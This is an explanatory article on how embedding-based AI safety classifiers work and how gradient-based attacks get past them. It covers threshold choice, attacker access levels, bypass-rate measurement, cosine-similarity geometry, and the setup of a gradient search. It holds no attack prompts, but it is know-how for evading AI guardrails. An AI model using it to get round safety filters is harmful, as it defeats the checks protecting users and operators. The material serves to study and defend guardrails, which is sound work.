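# Gradient-Based Attacks on Embedding-Based Safety Classifiers

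## How a safety classifier uses embeddings

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail, is a model that decides whether to block an input or output of an AI system. Companies that run chatbots and image generators use these classifiers to check inputs, outputs, or both. Many classifiers convert the text or image into an embedding, a list of numbers computed by a neural network, and block it if the embedding is too close to those of known harmful material. This method catches rewordings that a list of banned terms would miss, and it takes little compute.

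Using embeddings also makes the classifier vulnerable to attack. The network computes the embedding by ordinary arithmetic, so anyone who has its parameters can calculate the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the input changes the harm score fastest. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker uses the gradient to make a small change that lowers the score, then repeats the process until the classifier permits the input. The attack relies on closeness between embeddings being only an approximate measure of closeness in meaning.

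### From a text to a vector

The network that produces an embedding is called an encoder. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes the usual design. A pretrained language model, almost always a transformer, reads the text and produces one vector per word or word fragment, each adjusted for the words around it. A pooling step then combines these vectors into one, for instance by averaging them. The resulting vector has the same length whether the text is a sentence or a page. For example, BGE-small, an open encoder that two of the filters below use, always produces a vector of 384 numbers.

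The individual numbers rarely mean anything a person could name. What matters is where embeddings lie relative to one another, and that comes from training. Developers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and set each pair against texts that have nothing to do with it. They then adjust the encoder's parameters to make a quantity called the InfoNCE loss as small as possible:

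loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the two members of the pair, each s⁻ is the similarity between the first text and an unrelated one, and τ, the temperature, is a small constant that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 0.1 and there is one unrelated text. If the encoder gives both candidates a similarity of 0.5, the fraction is one half and the loss is 0.69. If it gives the true partner 0.8 and the unrelated text 0.3, the fraction is 0.993 and the loss drops below 0.01. Minimizing the loss over many pairs moves related texts closer together and unrelated ones further apart. This loss is still in use, and *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) applies it in all three stages of training.

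The similarity in the formula is normally cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two embeddings (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) divided by the product of their lengths. For example, suppose embeddings have only two numbers, with a forbidden example at (3, 4) and a new request at (4, 3). The dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A question about the weather at (−4, 3) has a dot product of −12 + 12 = 0 with the forbidden example, so its similarity is 0 and the two vectors form a right angle. Doubling the request's embedding to (8, 6) leaves its similarity at 0.96, because the extra length cancels. Many systems therefore rescale every embedding to length 1, which places all texts on the surface of a sphere and makes cosine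 similarity equal to the dot product.

### Four rules for turning a vector into a decision

The simplest rule uses a list of forbidden examples. The filter computes the similarity between the new text and each example, and blocks the text if any similarity reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the toy filter above would block the request and allow the weather question.

API7, which sells gateway software for AI traffic, builds this rule into a product called AISIX. API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails* explains that the operator chooses an embedding model, enters "deny" examples, and must set a threshold, which has no default. The operator can also list approved topics, in which case the gateway refuses any message that resembles none of them. A comparable plugin from the gateway maker Kong also requires a threshold, and the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion applies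 the same kind of rule to pictures.

A filter can store the centre of a harmful class, which is the average of its embeddings, instead of every example. This saves memory and smooths out odd examples, but a single centre can mislead. For example, if two forbidden examples lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1), their centre is (0.5, 0.5). Each example has a similarity of only 0.71 to the centre, while a text at (1, 1) matches the centre perfectly even though its similarity to each example is also only 0.71. *HoloAegis* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) gets around this by splitting the examples into clusters and storing up to 300 centres each for unsafe and safe text. Its filter then compares how close an input is to its ten nearest unsafe centres and its ten nearest safe ones. In the paper's test on toxic prompts, at thresholds that caught 90% of the toxic ones, this filter blocked 10.8% of harmless prompts, while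 plain similarity to the raw harmful examples blocked 34.7%. Some of that improvement probably comes from using safe centres, which the plain method lacked.

A third option is to learn the dividing line from labelled data. The developer freezes the encoder, leaving its parameters unchanged, and trains a small classifier head that turns an embedding into a score. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, trained seven kinds of head on BGE-small embeddings of 13,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless prompts. The simplest, logistic regression, has one weight per entry of the embedding. It computes z = w · x + b, where x is the embedding, w the list of weights and b a constant, and converts z into a probability of harm, p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The filter blocks the prompt if p is at least 0.25, which happens exactly when z is at least −1.10. The decision therefore depends only on which side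 of the flat surface w · x + b = −1.10 the embedding falls on. The input's margin is the distance between its score and the threshold.

Finally, a developer can fine-tune the encoder and its head together. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) does this with DeBERTa-v3-base, a Microsoft encoder, and a head that sorts prompts into 22 classes. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) studies a detector of prompt injection, which means instructions smuggled into a model's input. The detector uses the same encoder, whose 12 transformer layers feed a head with two outputs.

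These fine-tuned models are still embedding filters, even though they don't compute distances. The finished model turns the text into a vector, and the head divides the space of vectors into a region it blocks and a region it allows. Fine-tuning moves the texts relative to the boundary but doesn't remove it. With two outputs and a linear last layer, the boundary is again a flat surface in the space of the vectors that enter that layer. Some of Reflex-Guard's other heads are ensembles of decision trees, which also divide the space into blocked and allowed regions, but with a stepped boundary instead of a flat one.

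When embeddings lie on the unit sphere, the centre rule is a linear head. An embedding x has similarity of at least T to the centre C exactly when C · x / |C| is at least T, so the weights are the average of some example embeddings, scaled to unit length. Both methods therefore divide the embeddings with a plane, though they may choose different planes.

### The export-control comparison

Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, of Hokkaido University, compared these two methods in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*. They wanted a cheap filter for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export-control law, to keep off-topic queries from reaching an expensive language model. The first method averaged the embeddings of 86 legitimate questions and refused any query too far from that centre. This reverses the centre rule by using a centre for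 permitted text. The second method was a linear support vector machine, a head that places a flat boundary to separate two classes as widely as possible. They trained it on the same 86 questions and 86 off-topic ones.

The researchers attacked the filters without using gradients. They put one to five random export-control terms in front of each off-topic query to try to move its embedding towards the permitted region. The table shows the share of 336 such queries that each filter still refused.

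| Encoder | SVM, 1 term | SVM, 5 terms | Centre, 1 term | Centre, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-bert-base-ja-en | 89% | 57% | 78% | 20% |
| bert-base-japanese | 96% | 64% | 71% | 58% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 98% | 68% | 55% | 9% |
| bge-m3 | 97% | 70% | 71% | 29% |
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 98% | 51% | 99% | 100% |

Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centre is the more robust method. Their last row strongly supports this, but the other four rows contradict it. On a smaller set of 34 queries, once the attacker added four or five terms, the centre was more robust with only one more encoder, the Japanese BERT. They argue that a centre measures distance from the core of the topic, whereas an attacker can push a query across a learned boundary. This is hard to accept because the centre rule also has a boundary, and with the multilingual-e5 encoder, adding five terms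 left 91% of off-topic queries on the permitted side.

The perfect score is also hard to interpret because the study reports no false positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs (here, genuine export-control questions) that a filter blocks. A filter that blocked every input would score 100% too. The result may therefore reflect a very good encoder, or a threshold so strict that it would block many legitimate questions from real users, and the published numbers are not enough to tell which.

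### Speed, cost and the trouble with thresholds

The main alternative to an embedding filter is a large language model that judges each message, which usually handles context better. Li and colleagues compared their own filter with WildGuard, a seven-billion-parameter judge, on distinguishing dangerous requests from innocent ones that resemble them. WildGuard reached an AUC of 0.98, and their filter reached 0.63. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful input above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.) On another benchmark, HarmBench, their filter reached 0.99 and WildGuard reached 0.79.

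The small filters are reliably fast. Li and colleagues' filter takes 10.6 milliseconds per input on a modest graphics card. Nearly all of that is spent on the encoder, and the comparison with the stored centres takes only 0.15 milliseconds. *Semalith v1.4* reports 11.6 milliseconds, against 387 for Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter judge from Meta. Such ratios depend a lot on the set-up. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) measured the same Llama Guard model at 111 milliseconds, and a guard that writes out its reasoning first at 4.4 seconds per query. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) points out that a company that screens both the prompt and the answer incurs the delay twice, plus network time if the guard runs elsewhere. *JavelinGuard* (2025) also argues for small encoders over models like GPT-4o because they are faster.

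Reflex-Guard's abstract reports 95.9% recall (the share of harmful prompts caught) at 37.6 milliseconds, but these figures come from different classifier heads. The head with the best recall took about 45 milliseconds, or 70 on average when Ahmed and colleagues timed the whole pipeline. They also got the slower systems' timings from earlier papers rather than running those systems on the same machine. The gap is large enough that the broad conclusion, that Reflex-Guard is faster, still holds.

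The price of the similarity rules is that somebody has to choose a number, and a number that suits one encoder says nothing about the next. The clearest evidence comes from a test that API7 ran on 1 September 2026 and published in API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*. The company scored the same 250 texts with five encoders. These are the results for English examples and English traffic, with 75 attack texts and 40 harmless ones per encoder:

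| Encoder | Highest score, unrelated harmless text | Highest score, harmless text on a related topic | Median score, attack text | Lowest threshold blocking at most 5% of harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.198 | 0.462 | 0.487 | 0.43 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.228 | 0.498 | 0.448 | 0.47 |
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.459 | 0.657 | 0.664 | 0.63 |
| bge-m3 | 0.480 | 0.629 | 0.600 | 0.61 |
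| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.542 | 0.676 | 0.731 | 0.67 |

A threshold of 0.55 blocks none of the harmless texts with text-embedding-3-large and 55% of them with gemini-embedding-001. Older AISIX policies used a threshold of 0.75 if the operator didn't set one. That is above the median attack score of every encoder in the table, so at least half of these attack texts would have passed with any of these encoders. With text-embedding-3-large, the median attack score also fell from 0.487 to 0.378 when the traffic was in Chinese but the forbidden examples were in English. The samples are small, and 5% of 40 texts is only two texts, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

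The training loss may explain this. Adding the same constant to every similarity multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the loss doesn't change. An encoder that gives a true partner 0.8 and an unrelated text 0.3 therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 0.6 and 0.1. The size of the gap also depends on the temperature. At the value of 0.02 in *Giga-Embeddings*, a gap of 0.1 has the same effect on the loss as a gap of 0.5 in the earlier example, where τ was 0.1. Training thus determines how texts rank against each other, but mostly doesn't fix the absolute level of their scores.

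Vendors differ in how much they tell customers about similarity scores and thresholds. API7's *AISIX 1.0.0* (2026) warns that a similarity score is not the probability that a request is malicious. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard*, which works with embedding models from Mistral, OpenAI and Azure OpenAI, gives general guidelines that describe an allow threshold of 0.95 to 1.0 as very strict matching.

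### What the attacker can see

How an attacker crosses the boundary depends on how much access they have to the filter. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access, including the parameters of the encoder and the head (or the stored examples), and can compute gradients. With access to scores only, the attacker can submit an input and see its score, but has to find out by trial which changes lower it. With access to decisions only, the attacker learns just whether the input was blocked or allowed. For example, if the threshold is 0.47 and an edit lowers a text's score from 0.60 to 0.50, an attacker who sees scores knows that the edit helped, but one who sees only decisions can't tell, because the text is blocked both times.

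When the AISIX gateway refuses a request from an ordinary caller, it returns an error that names the guardrail. Only the operator sees the score, the threshold and the closest forbidden example. Another version of API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails* explains that a caller who saw the matching example could map out the whole policy by probing.

Real attackers often know only part of the filter. Anyone can download BGE-small, so an attacker may have the exact encoder and lack only the head or the examples. The attacker can then build a substitute, attack it with gradients, and hope that the result also works on the real filter, which researchers call transfer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists white-box evasion, black-box evasion (without the parameters) and transferability separately in its taxonomy of attacks. Developers of embedding filters have mostly tested against weaker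 attackers. Li and colleagues concede that an attacker could infer the positions of their fixed centres. Ahmed and colleagues tested prompts with adversarial suffixes but left out attackers who know the encoder or the classifier.

### Counting successes

A successful attack must get past the filter and still achieve the attacker's goal. Replacing a forbidden request with a question about the weather would meet only the first condition. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training), formally requires that the guardrail return "allow" and that a judge find that the model's response meets the harmful objective. It therefore reports two rates. The pass-guardrail rate counts inputs that the filter let through, and the attack success rate counts those that also produced the harmful response. For an image filter,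 the equivalent requirement is that the altered picture still shows what the filter was meant to stop. This requirement matters especially for gradient attacks, because a search that only tries to lower a score does nothing to preserve the meaning of the text.

Neither rate means much without the false positive rate, since a filter can look strong just by refusing a lot of inputs. Ahmed and colleagues report a false positive rate of 5.4% for their logistic head, though their accuracy and recall figures imply a rate closer to 7%. AUC avoids the choice of threshold by measuring how well the classifier ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones. If two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful text scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. But a deployed filter runs at one threshold, where it can perform worse than its AUC suggests.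 *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) tested Google's guard model ShieldGemma first with ordinary harmless instructions and then with harmless questions that sound dangerous. AUC fell from 0.99 to between 0.76 and 0.86. At a threshold that blocks 1% of harmless inputs, the share of harmful prompts ShieldGemma caught fell from 80–95% to 15–31%.

The most informative measure of an attack is usually the bypass rate, the share of inputs blocked before the attack that are allowed after it. The result depends heavily on the denominator. In API7's test, a filter using text-embedding-3-small with a threshold of 0.47 blocked 35 of the 75 attack texts and allowed the other 40, though none had been optimised. If an attacker hypothetically reworked the 35 blocked texts and got 14 of them past the filter, the bypass rate would be 14 out of 35, or 40%.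 Dividing by all 75 texts would instead give about 19%.

- Out of the 35 texts that the filter had blocked, 14 now pass, a bypass rate of 40%.
- Out of all 75 texts, the attack converted 14, or 19%.
- Counting everything that passes, including the 40 that never needed an attack, gives 54 out of 75, or 72%.
- If the attacker made ten attempts per text and each success took just one of them, 14 out of 350 attempts worked, or 4%.
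- If only 7 of the 14 still do what the attacker wanted, the bypass rate with effect intact is 20%.

The same experiment therefore yields anything from 4% to 72%. The export-control study omits the starting point. It gives refusal rates for queries with one to five added terms but not for the same queries with no added terms, so a reader cannot tell how many queries got through because of the attack.

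## Why cosine similarity leaves room for error

An attacker who edits a blocked text wants to keep its meaning while bringing its similarity to the forbidden examples below the threshold. A filter based on cosine similarity may treat the edited text differently from the original even when their embeddings are very close. Basic trigonometry shows exactly how far the similarity can fall for a given distance between the two embeddings.

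### How far a small change can move a similarity

Let s be the cosine similarity between the original text and a forbidden example, and c the similarity between the edited text and the original. Each is the cosine of an angle, and angles between embeddings add up the way distances do on a globe. Someone who stands 32 degrees from the North Pole and walks 5 degrees in any direction ends up between 27 and 37 degrees from it. In the same way, the edited text's angle to the forbidden example lies between arccos s − arccos c and arccos s + arccos c. Taking cosines, and using the school formula for the cosine of a sum, gives the range of similarities open to the edited text:

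cs − √(1−c²)√(1−s²) ≤ new similarity ≤ cs + √(1−c²)√(1−s²)

*A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (Schubert, 2021) derives both the upper and lower bounds to speed up database searches, and shows that they are tight. The edited text's similarity to the forbidden example reaches the lower bound when the edit turns its embedding directly away from that example.

Suppose a text has a similarity of 0.85 to a forbidden example and the filter blocks at 0.80. The table shows what edits of different sizes could do.

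| Similarity to the original (c) | Rotation | Lowest similarity to the forbidden example | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 0.996 | 5.1° | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.98 | 11.5° | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.54 | 0.99 |

The original text is 31.8 degrees from the forbidden example (similarity 0.85) and the threshold is at 36.9 degrees (0.80), so rotating the text's embedding about 5 degrees away from the example is enough to cross it. The filter can therefore allow an input whose similarity to a blocked text is 0.996. If an edited text's similarity to the original is c = 0.95, its similarity to the forbidden example can range from 0.64 to 0.97, so two equally small edits can put one text far below the threshold and the other close to the forbidden example.

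Developers often measure a change as 1 minus the cosine similarity. Schubert points out that this measure violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. A turn of 5 degrees measures 0.004, but two such turns in the same direction measure 0.015 together, about four times as much as one. A series of edits that each look negligible can therefore produce a larger change than the sum of their measured sizes.

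The same drop in cosine similarity also takes less rotation when the starting similarity is lower. Falling from 1.00 to 0.95 takes 18 degrees, from 0.85 to 0.80 takes 5.1, and from 0.52 to 0.47 takes 3.3. The last figure is the relevant one for an encoder like text-embedding-3-small, for which API7 found a workable threshold of 0.47 in its test.

A longer list of forbidden examples makes the attacker's job harder. If the text's embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.85 to two examples that lie in unrelated directions from it, the attacker can't rotate it directly away from both, and the smallest rotation that avoids detection grows from 5.1 to 6.8 degrees. With ten such examples, it is about 11 degrees.

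The same angle, like the same threshold, can mean different things for different encoders. An ordinary rewording might move an embedding by 1 degree with one encoder and by 20 degrees with another, and the bound doesn't predict how far.

### A linear head, and why gradients beat noise

The same calculation works for a linear head. If the embedding x and the weights w are both rescaled to length 1, the score w · x is the cosine of the angle between them. A text that scores 0.10 lies 84.3 degrees from w, and one that scores 0.05 lies 87.1 degrees from it. If the threshold is 0.05, rotating the first text's embedding 2.9 degrees directly away from w brings it to the boundary. In general, a small change suffices whenever |w · x| is much smaller than the length of w (*Mathematical theory of deep learning*, 2024).

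For a linear score, the gradient with respect to the embedding is w, so the attacker lowers the score fastest by moving the embedding along −w. A random step of the same size barely changes the score. The squares of a random unit vector's 768 entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/768 and a typical entry is 1/√768, or about 0.036. The vector's component along w is typically the same size, because w is just one direction among 768. A 2.9-degree step has length 0.05, so a random one typically changes the score by 0.05 × 0.036, or about 0.002, and is as likely to raise it as to lower it. A step of the same length along −w lowers the score by 0.05, which is √768, or about 28, times as much.

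Rotating the embedding further in a random direction is a poor substitute for following the gradient. For half of all random directions, the embedding has to rotate more than 60 degrees before the classifier's score falls to 0.05. Its cosine similarity to the original is then below 0.5, so the new text probably no longer has much to do with the original.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the √d rule for linear classifiers with d inputs and extended it to boundaries that don't curve too sharply. They also considered an attacker who can search for the best direction only within m random dimensions. This attacker needs a change about √(d/m) times the smallest possible one. With 1% of the dimensions, that factor is only 10, whatever d is, so an attacker who controls a small fraction of the directions keeps much of the advantage. *Analysis of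 classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found that a linear classifier in 2,500 dimensions is at least 15 times more robust to random noise than to adversarial noise.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed every pixel in images of handwritten digits by a small fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Their neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Training the same kind of network on images altered this way cut the error rate to 17.9%. Training it on images with random noise of the same size instead left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. The random changes mostly cancelled out, so the training images rarely contained the combination of changes that causes errors.

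*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, a recent preprint by Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), tests logistic heads trained to detect toxic comments from fixed embeddings, adding random noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update. AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance, at a noise level that the paper equates with a turn of about 1 degree. But the paper's formula adds noise of size 0.02 to each of 896 numbers, which makes a total length of about 0.6 and a turn of about 31 degrees. A drop is unsurprising after a turn that large, so the result does not contradict the √d argument, as it would if random turns of 1 degree had caused it.

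Sahoo and colleagues report that adding one fixed vector to every embedding also brought AUC down to about chance. This result is harder to accept, because the addition should shift every linear score by nearly the same amount, leaving the ranking of the texts, and so the AUC, almost unchanged.

### Two ways to be wrong

A low score on an edited text is an error only if the edit preserved the text's meaning. For linear classifiers, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* makes this precise by comparing the learned boundary with the true one. If the input is further from the true boundary than from the learned one, a small change can mislead the classifier by moving the input across the learned boundary but not the true one. If the two boundaries meet at a large angle, such a change can exist even when the input is closer to the true boundary.

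Consider a filter that should block requests to delete a company's customer records. If it blocks "delete the customer records" but allows "erase the client files", it makes a sensitivity error, because it treats two requests with the same meaning differently. If it also blocks "do not delete the customer records", it makes an invariance error, because its decision stays the same when the meaning changes.

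In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) distinguished between reacting to a change that doesn't matter and failing to react to one that does. They noticed that the same successful attack input can count as either error, depending on which text it is compared with. The filter makes the first error if the input is compared with the harmful text that the attacker rewrote, and the second if it is compared with a nearby harmless text. An attacker can therefore either make a harmful text score low or make a low-scoring text harmful.

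To show how much an image can change without affecting a network's output, Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can also run backwards, computing an image from its internal numbers. They combined the 1,000 class scores from one image with all the remaining numbers from another, then computed the corresponding image. It looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. ResNet-152, an ordinary network, was vulnerable to a gradient-based version of the same attack. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the usual training loss, which encourages extracting enough information to predict the label but not representing everything else that bears on the class.

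Reducing one error can increase the other. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) attacked a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images when each pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered digits within that limit until people read them as different digits. The guarantee still held, so the classifier often gave the original digit as its answer and agreed with people on only 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and 12% of those altered by hand.

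Tramèr and colleagues trace this to a mismatch between distance and meaning. They call a distance aligned with human labels if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. They then prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task, since anyone who had one could classify a new input by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Similarly, a cosine similarity that always placed harmful texts closer to the forbidden examples than harmless texts would already be a perfect harm classifier, so developers can't avoid the difficulty of classifying harm by choosing a different distance.

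### Which explanations carry over to text

Goodfellow and colleagues explain sensitivity errors by linearity. If a model has 1,000 inputs with weights of about 0.1, changing each input by 0.01 in the right direction moves the score by about 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1, although no single input has changed noticeably. This explanation is exact for logistic regression. Their sign method raised the error rate of a logistic model that tells 3s from 7s to 99%, up from 1.6%. They suggest that deep networks behave linearly enough to fail in the same way.

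For a logistic head on a frozen encoder, the linear explanation of adversarial examples is exact for changes to the embedding. It has less support for changes to the text, which pass through a deep transformer before reaching the embedding. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how often a network's behaviour changes along straight lines through the input space and found that it was less linear in attack directions than in random ones. This contradicts the assumption behind the linear account of deep networks, but gradients are still useful because an attacker can recompute them after every step.

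Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional space. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied artificial data on high-dimensional spheres and proved that, for any model, the error rate limits the average distance from a point to the nearest error. Even a small error region is therefore close to most points. A 768-dimensional sphere illustrates why, since about 95% of embeddings spread evenly over it would lie within 4 degrees of any given flat boundary through its centre.

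Shafahi and colleagues proved a related theorem for inputs that fill a cube with sides of length 1. A randomly chosen member of a class is either misclassified already, or becomes so after a change of length at most ε, with a probability of at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If three classes each spread evenly over a third of the cube, U is 3, and a change of length 1 suffices for at least 98% of inputs. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 1 averages less than one grey level per value.

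Real pictures aren't spread out like this. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured the volume of a box around each class of photographs at increasing resolutions. The volume shrank at least exponentially with the number of pixels, so U becomes enormous and the formula returns a negative number, which is uninformative. Yet attacks got easier as the resolution rose. One of their models put a trained head on a frozen CLIP encoder, a network that embeds images and captions in a shared space. On photographs of seeds, the mean squared change needed to fool this model on 90% of the pictures fell tenfold between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. This model was also the easiest of the four undefended models to fool at every resolution. The size of the encoder's input can't explain the trend, because the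 pipeline resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before encoding it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes that the sphere theorems probably don't explain practical attacks by themselves.

Text fits the theorems even less well. A text is a sequence of words from a finite vocabulary, so the possible texts do not form a cube that an attacker can move around in. The embeddings lie on a sphere but are far from evenly spread over it. Two random directions in 768 dimensions hardly ever have a similarity above 0.15. In API7's test, unrelated harmless texts reached similarities between 0.20 and 0.54, partly because many encoders give all their embeddings a common direction.

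A point from *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) seems to carry over better. When data occupy a thin surface within a high-dimensional space, training fixes the decision boundary on that surface but leaves it poorly determined just off the surface, where there are many directions to move. A head trained on 26,000 prompts has learned where ordinary prompts lie, but strange strings of words may land where the training data didn't determine which side of the boundary is harmful.

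### Topic, intent and negation

Excessive invariance is the explanation that fits text encoders most naturally, because the training loss described earlier rewards an encoder only for the distinctions its training examples require. In the earlier example, similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 already brought the loss close to zero, which left the encoder almost nothing to learn. If the pair was a question about deleting records and a passage that answers it, and the unrelated text was about football, the encoder may have reached those similarities by recognising the topic alone. The loss is unaffected by where the encoder places a passage that contradicts the answer, because no such passage appears in the loss sum.

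If the developer adds the opposite passage as another negative example and the encoder gives it a similarity of 0.78, the loss jumps to 0.60, and training then pushes the two strongly apart. The method does not prevent an encoder from representing negation, but the developer has to supply pairs that require it. Intent is harder to represent, because a safety officer and a thief may ask about the same lock in nearly the same words. A search engine should return the same article to both, so an encoder trained for search should place their questions close together.

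Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, measured both errors in two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One attack replaced words with synonyms to make the model change its answer. The other replaced a single word with its antonym, and succeeded if the model kept its answer even though the correct one had changed. Against BERT, the synonym attack succeeded 36% of the time and the antonym attack 56%. After BERT was trained to withstand synonym swaps, the synonym attack's success rate fell to 11%, but the antonym attack's rose to 63%. The same training raised the antonym attack's success rate against RoBERTa from 56% to 67%.

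They also tried a loss that pulls synonym versions towards the original embedding and pushes antonym versions away. This brought antonym attacks on BERT down to about 34% and synonym attacks down to about 26%, still well above 11%. These were task classifiers, and an antonym is a cruder change than a shift of intent. Still, the result agrees with the calculation above, since the model learned the contrast once the training pairs contained it. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) likewise suspected, in their study of GPT-4-generation chatbots, *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, that safety mechanisms rely too much on surface features and too little on intent.

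### What moving the threshold can and cannot do

An operator who learns of a bypass will probably want to lower the threshold. To keep blocking a text that scores 0.85 after any edit that leaves it at a similarity of at least 0.95 to the original, the operator would have to lower the threshold from 0.80 to 0.64, by the table above. The filter would then also block every harmless text that scores between 0.64 and 0.80. With gemini-embedding-001, API7 needed a threshold of at least 0.67 to block no more than 5% of its harmless texts, so a threshold of 0.64 would block more than 5% of them. Raising the threshold would make the bypass easier. At 0.84, the attacker would need to turn the embedding by only 1.1 degrees, compared with 5.1 at 0.80.

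Once a harmless text scores above a harmful one, no threshold can block the harmful text and allow the harmless one. If the harmless text scores 0.70 and the harmful one 0.60, a threshold of 0.60 or less blocks both and one above 0.70 allows both. Any threshold in between gets both wrong, blocking the harmless text and allowing the harmful one. This is a simple example of the misalignment that Tramèr and colleagues describe, and it occurs in ordinary data, without any attacker. In API7's test of text-embedding-3-small, one harmless text on a related topic scored 0.498, while half of the attack texts scored 0.448 or less. No threshold could have caught even half of the attacks without blocking that harmless text.

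An attack lowers the scores of harmful texts into the range of harmless ones. Moving the threshold changes which mistakes the filter makes, but it doesn't restore the original order of the scores. To do that, the developer has to change the encoder, the head or the examples.

### A nearby point may have no text

These calculations about points on a sphere prove that an embedding 5 degrees away lies on the allowed side, but they don't prove that any text has that embedding. The attacker can't set the 768 numbers directly and can only choose a text for the encoder to convert into them. The thin-surface argument can also count against the attacker, because the many directions in which the boundary is poorly determined may contain few texts, or no readable ones.

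Images give the attacker more freedom than text because each pixel can change slightly. An ordinary image file stores only 256 levels per colour, though, so the attacker still has to round. In text, the smallest possible change is a different character or token (a word or word fragment), which may have a large effect on the embedding.

With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 600,000 ways to replace one token in a 20-token text. For a toy calculation, suppose each replacement turned the embedding by 2.9 degrees in a random direction. A typical replacement would change the linear score from the earlier example by 0.002, but the best of the 600,000 would lower it by nearly 0.009. About six rounds of picking the best replacement would lower the score from 0.10 to 0.05, so the attacker would succeed without reaching the ideal point. These assumptions favor the attacker. Real replacements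 don't turn the embedding in random directions, and most would make the sentence incoherent, leaving a text that passes the filter but no longer contains a request.

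## How a gradient search finds an input the classifier accepts

The toy search at the end of the last section picked the best of 600,000 possible replacements in every round. Testing each one would mean running the classifier about 3.6 million times over six rounds. An attacker who has the classifier's parameters can use the gradient to estimate the effect of every replacement at once, then test only the most promising ones.

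### The problem the attacker has to solve

Let x be the original input, x′ the edited one and g the classifier's score. The attacker wants to

minimise g(x′), subject to sim(x′, x) ≥ κ, with x′ still having its effect on the system behind the filter.

κ is the minimum similarity required between the edited input x′ and the original. The filter allows x′ if g(x′) is below the threshold T.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) set up nearly the same problem for malware detectors in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, with a maximum distance instead of a minimum similarity. They kept lowering the score after it passed the threshold, because an operator could stop an input that barely passes by adjusting the threshold slightly.

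When the filter compares texts with forbidden examples, κ and T limit two different similarities. The floor κ sets how similar the edited text must stay to the original, and the attacker wants to keep this similarity high. The threshold T limits the edited text's similarity to the forbidden examples, which the attacker wants to lower. The operator chooses T, while the attacker, or a researcher imitating one, chooses κ. In the last section's example, no edit that meets a floor of 0.999 gets past the filter, but many that meet a floor of 0.95 do.

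The attacker also has to choose how to measure closeness to the original. Cosine similarity from the filter's own encoder repeats the encoder's mistakes, so an encoder that is insensitive to negation will place a text and its opposite close together. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe three common measures for images: the number of pixels changed, the straight-line distance, and the largest change to any one pixel. They note that none of these matches human perception perfectly.

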